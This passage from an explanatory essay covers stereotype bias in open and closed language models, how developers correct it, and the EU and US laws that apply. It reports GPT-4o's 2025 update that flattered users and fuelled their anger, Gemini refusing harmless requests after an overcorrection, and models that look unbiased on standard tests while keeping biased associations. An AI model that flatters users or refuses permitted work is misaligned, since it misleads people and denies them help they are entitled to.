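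The researchers also had models complete sentences that began "a gay person is". Llama 2's completions were negative 70% of the time and GPT-2's 60%. When asked about British and Zulu people, the models gave British men a range of jobs, including doctor and bank clerk, but were more likely to describe Zulu men as gardeners or security guards. In about 20% of the texts about Zulu women, they were servants, cooks or housekeepers.

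The two open models had the most significant gender bias, and The Star reports that GPT-3.5 was less biased than both. Leona Verdadero, the UNESCO policy specialist, told Tech & Learning that GPT-3.5 was less biased overall than GPT-2 but still biased, especially against women and girls. UNESCO still saw the open models' openness as an advantage, because researchers around the world could work together to correct their biases.

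The study found serious faults in these two open models, but it can't show that openness caused them, because the models also differed in age and training.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | open | base model only |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | closed | post-trained as an assistant |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | open | published in base and post-trained versions |

GPT-2 had never been through post-training, so comparing it with GPT-3.5 mostly compares an unfinished model with a finished one. If UNESCO used the base version of Llama 2, the same is true of comparing Llama 2 with GPT-3.5. Age alone can't explain the results, since Llama 2 was the newest of the three and wrote more negative completions about gay people than GPT-2 did. Meta may have chosen different training data or put less effort into reducing stereotypes, which a company could also do with a closed model.

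### Have newer tests settled it?

Newer tests confirm that open models can be biased, but most don't isolate the effect of openness. The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) describes research in which open models recommended equally qualified women for lower-paid jobs. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's audit, models playing recruiters gave women lower scores when job advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". The effect size was 0.31, where 0 means no difference and 1 means the two sets of scores don't overlap. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates much more, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76.

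Those figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary recruitment. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and each profile stated the candidate's gender or race outright. The researchers removed these labels and found that they had been the main cause of the differences. The audit also included no closed models, which can be biased in similar situations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi note that two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, marked down Black men in An and colleagues' résumé study.

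The type of bias has also changed since UNESCO's study. In *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had six widely used models write stories about people in different occupations, and the stories overrepresented women across those occupations. That is still a bias, but very different from the one in Llama 2's stories, which tended to put women in the garden with a husband. A 2024 verdict on open models may therefore be a poor guide to those of 2026.

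Newer and bigger models are not always fairer, though. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, of the Oxford Internet Institute, found in *Gender trouble in language models* that larger models can represent gender more rigidly. If so, a large closed model could be more biased about gender than a small open one.

A fairer comparison would use open and closed models that one company trained at about the same time. OpenAI's 2025 report on its two gpt-oss models comes close to this. Both models did about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, on the BBQ questions about stereotypes. This suggests that a company can publish a model's weights without accepting more bias of that kind. But OpenAI has more money for post-training than most developers of open models.

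### What outsiders can see and correct

With a closed chatbot, outsiders can usually study only its answers, and the company may replace the model before they finish. Open weights stay the same, so another team can repeat a test years later. Researchers can also see the probability that a model gives to "he" and "she" after "the nurse said that", instead of estimating it from thousands of answers. When developers publish the base version too, outsiders can work out which biases appeared at which stage of training. Bone and colleagues needed both versions to show that post-training had increased the penalty for older job candidates.

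Finding a bias is easier than correcting it everywhere. A university team can train a fairer version of Llama and publish it for free, but companies that use the old version have to hear about the new one and decide to switch. They may also worry that it is worse at something else. Independent developers, many of whom shrink or adapt other people's models, could help. Hugging Face reports that their share of downloads grew from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. If the most successful of these intermediaries offered the corrected version by default, many users would get it without looking for it, though a faulty version could spread the same way.

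Open weights may matter most for people whose languages the large companies neglect. The developers of Sea-Lion v4 could start from Qwen, which covers 119 languages, instead of paying to train a model from scratch. Hugging Face says governments can also train open models on local data, and that developers often choose the models that represent their languages best.

But a model that writes better Indonesian or Thai isn't necessarily less sexist in those languages. Local text contains local stereotypes, and few tests exist to detect them. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests for gender bias focus on English. It extends an existing test of 16 gender stereotypes to English and 29 other European languages, using translation software with checks by people. Tests like this let a local developer check whether its adapted model is fairer than the original,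 but Southeast Asian languages would need a test of their own.

### Does release bring more variety?

Open models give companies an alternative to the few large chatbots and let them change a model they dislike. But many of the modified models share a source. In February 2026, 69% of the new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's data were based on Qwen. Ten employers could buy recruitment software from ten companies and still get versions of the same model. Those versions would probably share many mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found for models with the same underlying design.

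Ten employers who each use their own version of an open model would probably vary more in how they judge candidates than ten who all use one closed model in the same way, because each company could have trained its version on different examples. How much more depends on the training. An adapter that teaches a model to use a company's preferred format may barely change its judgement of candidates, whereas extensive training on past hiring decisions could change it a lot, for better or worse.

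### What would people have used instead?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the debate should focus on marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. They propose starting with a specific threat, assessing how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences handle it, and then looking for evidence of what open models add. They applied this method to deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, and concluded that existing research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk.

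Their method also works for stereotypes, though here nobody has to intend any harm. Suppose that small companies use an open model for 100,000 hiring decisions, and that its bias wrongly denies a candidate an interview in 3% of them, or 3,000 cases. Without the model, the companies would have used a closed model with a 2% rate for 60,000 of the decisions and human recruiters with a 4% rate for the other 40,000. That would have led to 1,200 + 1,600 = 2,800 wrongful rejections. Releasing the open model therefore added 200 wrongful rejections, although the model was involved in 3,000.

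These rates are invented, and the result depends on them. Release would have added 1,000 rejections if all the companies would otherwise have used the closed model, and prevented 1,000 if they would all otherwise have used human recruiters.

Releasing a model's weights probably does little at present to spread bias through personal advice, because anyone with an internet connection can already ask ChatGPT or Gemini for free. Someone who switches from one of them to a chatbot based on Qwen swaps one set of stereotypes for another, and nobody has shown that the new set is generally worse.

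Release could add more harm in places that closed chatbots can't easily reach. Xinhua notes that open models appeal to organisations that need to keep sensitive data on their own servers. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patients' records to an outside company could run an open model itself for decisions it would otherwise have left to its doctors. If the model gives women's pain less weight than the doctors did, release has made that extra harm possible, and the model's developer may never hear about it.

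## Can a bias be corrected for all users at once, and what does the law require?

A company that finds a stereotype in its chatbot can change the answers a billion people get by changing one model, which nobody could do with a million teachers, recruiters and relatives. This is the strongest reply to the argument about reach, because the concentration that spreads a fault also makes it possible to remove it almost everywhere. But the company has to notice the fault and have something better to replace it with, and it has little legal reason to look for stereotypes in ordinary advice.

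Sendhil Mullainathan's 2019 New York Times essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, makes this reply by comparing two of his studies. In the first, he and another economist sent employers in Boston and Chicago résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. The second, later study examined software that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The software used patients' expected costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White ones, the software gave Black patients lower scores. When Mullainathan and his colleagues worked with the manufacturer to predict health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%, whereas he had no comparable way to correct the employers' bias.

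The hospital software was an easy case, though. It produced a single score, which the researchers could check against patients' actual health. A chatbot answers questions on all kinds of subjects, and for most of them there is no later record of what it should have said.

The share of a bias that a correction removes can matter more than how soon the correction comes. Suppose that a chatbot's bias changes 12,500 decisions a day, as in the earlier worked example, and that the human advisers it replaced would have changed 6,250. If the developer removes the bias completely after a year, the chatbot will have changed about 4.6 million decisions. The advisers would have reached that total by the end of the second year and exceeded it afterward. But if the correction removes only 40% of the bias, the chatbot still changes 7,500 decisions a day, so its total stays higher than the advisers' would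 have been.

### What a developer can change

The deepest correction is to the training data. A developer can filter out insulting text, or add copies of sentences with the genders swapped, so that "family" becomes as likely after "he" as after "she". The change reduces the bias in every model trained on the new data, including the base version. But training takes weeks or months, so this doesn't help people using the chatbot today. It also covers only the clues the developer thought of, so swapping pronouns, for example, won't remove a prejudice against a dialect.

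Post-training is quicker because it starts from a finished base model. Reinforcement learning at this stage greatly reduced name bias in OpenAI's tests. Post-training works best on the kinds of request the developer includes in the training, and it can introduce new faults, such as a larger penalty for older job candidates.

The fastest tool for correcting a bias is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation and that users normally don't see. A developer could add a rule that salary advice must not depend on gender and have it working within hours. OpenAI uses such instructions to specify when GPT-5.6 must ask for confirmation before acting on a user's computer, and lists being able to update them quickly as an advantage. But an instruction doesn't change the model's associations, so the rule may work when someone asks about salaries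 and fail when someone asks for a story about a pay negotiation.

None of these tools reaches every user. People who use ChatGPT get a new version automatically, but business customers who don't want their products to change without warning can often stay on a specific version until the developer retires it. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model. A correction also comes too late for a student whose professor has already sent a reference letter affected by the bias.

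Developers also need to find a bias before they can correct it. In *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI promised to use the results of its name-swap test in decisions about releasing future models. The test covers only text, but a voice can reveal a user's age, gender and accent even without a name.

OpenAI has since developed a way to estimate, before releasing a model, how often it will break the company's rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that family, researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used software to label the results. They forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 answers would violate the harassment policy. They checked the method by applying it to the older GPT-5.5 and comparing the estimates with the rates in its real answers. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

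A stereotype rate of 0.1% is 100 in 100,000, so a simulation like this could easily detect it. But while harassment is visible in a single answer, a stereotype may show up only when answers are compared, so the developer would have to run every message under at least two names. Monitoring after release has the same weakness.

### Three days of flattery

OpenAI made its fastest well-known correction in the spring of 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company first changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to soften the effect, then began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the next day that the withdrawal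 was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day (quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*).

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the fault arose because OpenAI gave too much weight in training to thumbs-up ratings, which record whether a user likes an answer at that moment.

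Neowin puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million at the time. If they sent messages at the same rate as users did that July, they would have sent about 5.6 billion in three days. The number of flattering answers must have been much smaller, since the update reached people gradually and some were using other models. Still, no human adviser could start flattering so many people over a weekend, or stop flattering them all by Tuesday.

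The case supports the argument that a bias can be corrected for all users at once, but only for faults that users can see. Someone who describes a foolish business plan and is told it is genius can tell that something is wrong, and many people posted such answers online. OpenAI's own checks had missed the problem. The company had no specific test for flattery before the release, and although some testers felt that the model was slightly off, the other results looked good. A chatbot that suggested slightly lower salaries to women would not draw as many complaints.

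OpenAI also had an earlier version of GPT-4o to return to. Withdrawing the latest version would not remove a stereotype that every version had learned from similar text.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users adjust ChatGPT's behaviour. Giving users more control is a sensible answer to complaints about tone, but it would do less about stereotypes, because a user who shares a stereotype has no reason to turn it off. It could also make bias harder to find, since the answers two people get might then differ for many reasons unrelated to their names.

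### Passing the test

A developer can also remove a stereotype from the answers it tests and leave it elsewhere. *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai et al., 2025) studied eight post-trained models that looked unbiased on standard tests. The researchers adapted the implicit association test for language models by giving a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words about home and work, and telling it to write one of the names next to each word. They also had models make decisions that involved comparing two people. Across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, the researchers found widespread biases that matched those in society.

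Bai and colleagues used comparisons because psychologists have found that these reveal more than separate judgements do. A model may call both Julia and Ben suitable for a management job when asked about each alone, but choose Ben whenever it has to pick one. A company that tests only the separate judgements would conclude that it had fixed the problem.

The word test may overstate how biased models are in ordinary use. The model has to assign every word to one of the names, so it cannot be neutral about any single word, and hardly any users make requests like that. Word associations also don't always carry over into decisions, as Morehouse and colleagues found with cover letters. Bai and colleagues' results justify testing more kinds of request, but they don't measure how many people get worse advice.

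### A correction that went too far

In February 2024 Google's attempt to avoid stereotypes in Gemini's images caused a different fault. About three weeks after Gemini became able to draw people, users noticed that it produced racially varied groups even when asked for German soldiers of 1943 or the founders of the United States. On 22 February Google stopped it from drawing people. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, which makes sense for a request such as "football players", but had failed to allow for requests where a range is plainly wrong. Gemini had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

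Switching the feature off was quick, but Google didn't start to bring it back until late August, and then only for paying customers. Removing the correction would have risked the older problem seen in Stable Diffusion's pictures, where financial managers were mostly White men. To avoid both problems, Google had to get the model to recognise when variety fits the request, which is much harder than restoring a saved version.

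### What would a neutral answer be?

Some disputes about bias would remain even if developers could make any correction they liked. About seven in eight American nurses are women. When users ask for a picture of a nurse, a chatbot could draw a woman seven times in eight to match the workforce, or half the time to avoid suggesting that nursing is women's work. If it always draws the most typical nurse, each picture will be realistic, but together they will exaggerate the imbalance because they will all show women.

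I would be hard to find a measurement that settles which of these is right, because people want different things from the picture.

Someone illustrating a report on the health service may want pictures that reflect its actual staff, while a teacher making a careers poster may want boys to see themselves in it. Salary advice poses a similar problem. Most people would say that a man and a woman with the same record should ask for the same pay, but a chatbot that predicts what employers will offer might be accurate in giving the woman a lower figure.

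A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and, by the order's definition, ideologically neutral. It classes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers. One example it gives is image generation that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order governs only federal purchases, but a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may adjust it for both.

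A developer that trains its model to write about more female engineers may see this as correcting a stereotype, while a federal buyer may see it as adding an ideology. A million human advisers would disagree about this, but a chatbot company picks one default for all its users. That makes a bias easier to correct and also gives a few companies unusual power over what counts as correct.

### Which laws cover a chatbot's advice?

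Discrimination law developed around formal decisions such as hiring and lending, and most newer AI laws also focus on such decisions. The table shows the status of the main rules in December 2026.

| Law | Status | Does it cover stereotyped advice to a user? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | in force since August 2025 | possibly, as a risk to fundamental rights |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | delayed until December 2027 | no, only uses such as hiring, credit and school admissions |
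| EU Digital Services Act: very large services | extra duties for ChatGPT start in January 2027 | possibly, at least where ChatGPT searches the web |
| EU equal-treatment directives | in force | possibly, if the advice counts as a worse service |
| US federal discrimination law | in force | generally no |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | starts on 1 January 2027 | generally no |
| California's rules on automated decisions | start on 1 January 2027 | no |

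### How European law counts users

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of likely harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Reach therefore counts, but it is unclear whether a very popular model with modest capabilities would meet the definition.

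The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing a systemic risk, and its criteria include how many people and businesses use them. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but sets no threshold for individual users.

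*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an outside study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats bias as a risk that becomes relevant when many people use a model, even if the model is far less capable than the best ones. UNESCO and OpenAI's researchers made a similar argument. But the study defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, which would leave out job applicants whose résumés the model ranks.

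EU law requires companies whose models pose a systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include risks to fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, so a company could count stereotypes among them, but it doesn't have to run a name-swap test. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. The code lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, but they decide whether bias is one of them.

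A developer that publishes a model under a free and open licence doesn't have to supply the usual technical documentation, which covers methods for detecting bias in the training data, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally counts as the developer of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Training an adapter takes far less, so these rules won't cover most models derived from Qwen. A recruitment product built on one would still fall under the rules for high-risk uses once those start to apply.

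The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was already subject to the law's general rules, but it is the first AI chatbot in the stricter tier (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce risks that include harm to fundamental rights.

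It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. The Commission classed it as a search engine, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that its 159.1 million European search users are only some of its users there. Many conversations involve no search. The two lawyers see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has yet to settle the question. The duties probably apply when Mary asks for current nursing salaries, but they may not when she asks whether nursing would suit her.

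The law sets no maximum rate of stereotypes, so OpenAI could assess the risk and conclude that it is small. But outsiders will be better able to check that conclusion. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and these researchers could ask for data to examine the results of its name-swap tests.

Older European law may apply more directly to advice. EU directives ban discrimination by sex and by ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services, however few customers a business has. A woman could argue that a chatbot breaks these rules if it consistently gives women worse help. A court would have to decide whether the rules cover career advice from a chatbot, especially as the directive on sex excludes education and media content. The argument also wouldn't work against a chatbot that makes every nurse in every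 story a woman, because all its users get the same service.

### Suing over a shared system in the United States

American discrimination law applies no matter how many users a chatbot has. Federal statutes forbid employers, lenders and landlords to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex, whether a person or a program makes the decision. An employer can break the law unintentionally if a hiring practice disproportionately excludes one group and the job doesn't justify it. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases of unintentional discrimination low priority, which leaves more of them to states and private lawsuits.

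Reach matters mostly when people want to sue as a group. In 2011 the Supreme Court stopped about 1.5 million women from suing Walmart together, largely because local managers had decided pay and promotion at their own discretion, so the women could not point to one practice that had affected them all. A screening program that many employers share might be such a practice, which would make its bias easier to challenge than the separate prejudices of thousands of managers.

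*Mobley v. Workday* is testing this idea. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join his age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the court also let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

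On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination and to refuse wider group claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the court filings, in which Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to set them up. If that is right, one model did not necessarily judge all the applicants to the more than 11,500 organisations that use Workday's software.

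Workday also argues that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a good reason not to treat a rejection as evidence of bias. But most job applications end in rejection or silence, so the similarity doesn't show that the two groups of employers rejected older people at the same rate. The applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants' side obtained contain no ages.

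The judge has not ruled on these arguments. Bot Mutiny gives 9 March 2027 as the date of the hearing, and BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) also puts it in March. The disputed features match résumés to jobs and find past applicants for recruiters, so even a clear victory for Mobley would do little to clarify how the law treats a chatbot that discourages people from applying.

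### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have imposed a general duty to prevent biased decisions by "high-risk" AI systems. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with one that drops that duty, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), from another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, attributes the change partly to industry pressure and a lawsuit by xAI, the company behind Grok.

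The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about a person's education, job, home, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits when software materially influences the result. It exempts chatbots that give information or recommendations if nobody intends them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. The law therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that steers Mary towards nursing. A recruiter who pastes in 200 résumés and asks for the best ten intends to use the chatbot for such a decision, so the employer would probably have to comply.

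Under the new law, employers must tell applicants that they use such software and, within 30 days, explain any rejection it influenced. Applicants can then correct wrong facts about themselves and ask for a person to review the decision where this is commercially reasonable. They have no right to correct a score or prediction. These rights help someone whose file has the wrong graduation date, but they do much less about a model that lowers every older applicant's chances by three percentage points, since each file may be accurate and the reviewer sees only one case.

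Rejected applicants can also ask for the software's name, version and developer, if the employer has that information. This could be more useful against shared bias, because someone in Kyle Behm's position in Colorado could ask each employer and find out whether they all used the same software.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so applicants cannot sue under it, though they can still use the state's existing discrimination law. The attorney general normally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that this promise is too vague to protect businesses.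 The planned focus is also a problem for applicants, because a bias that a model picked up from its training text is rarely intentional.

California's rules start on the same day but apply to fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover software only when it substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision. They do not cover an employer whose recruiter understands the software's ranking, weighs it against other information and can overrule it. In Wilson and colleagues' shortlisting experiment, people could overrule a biased AI but still largely followed its recommendations. Colorado's law would cover a ranking like that because it affected the outcome, but California's rules may not if the recruiter reviewed it properly.
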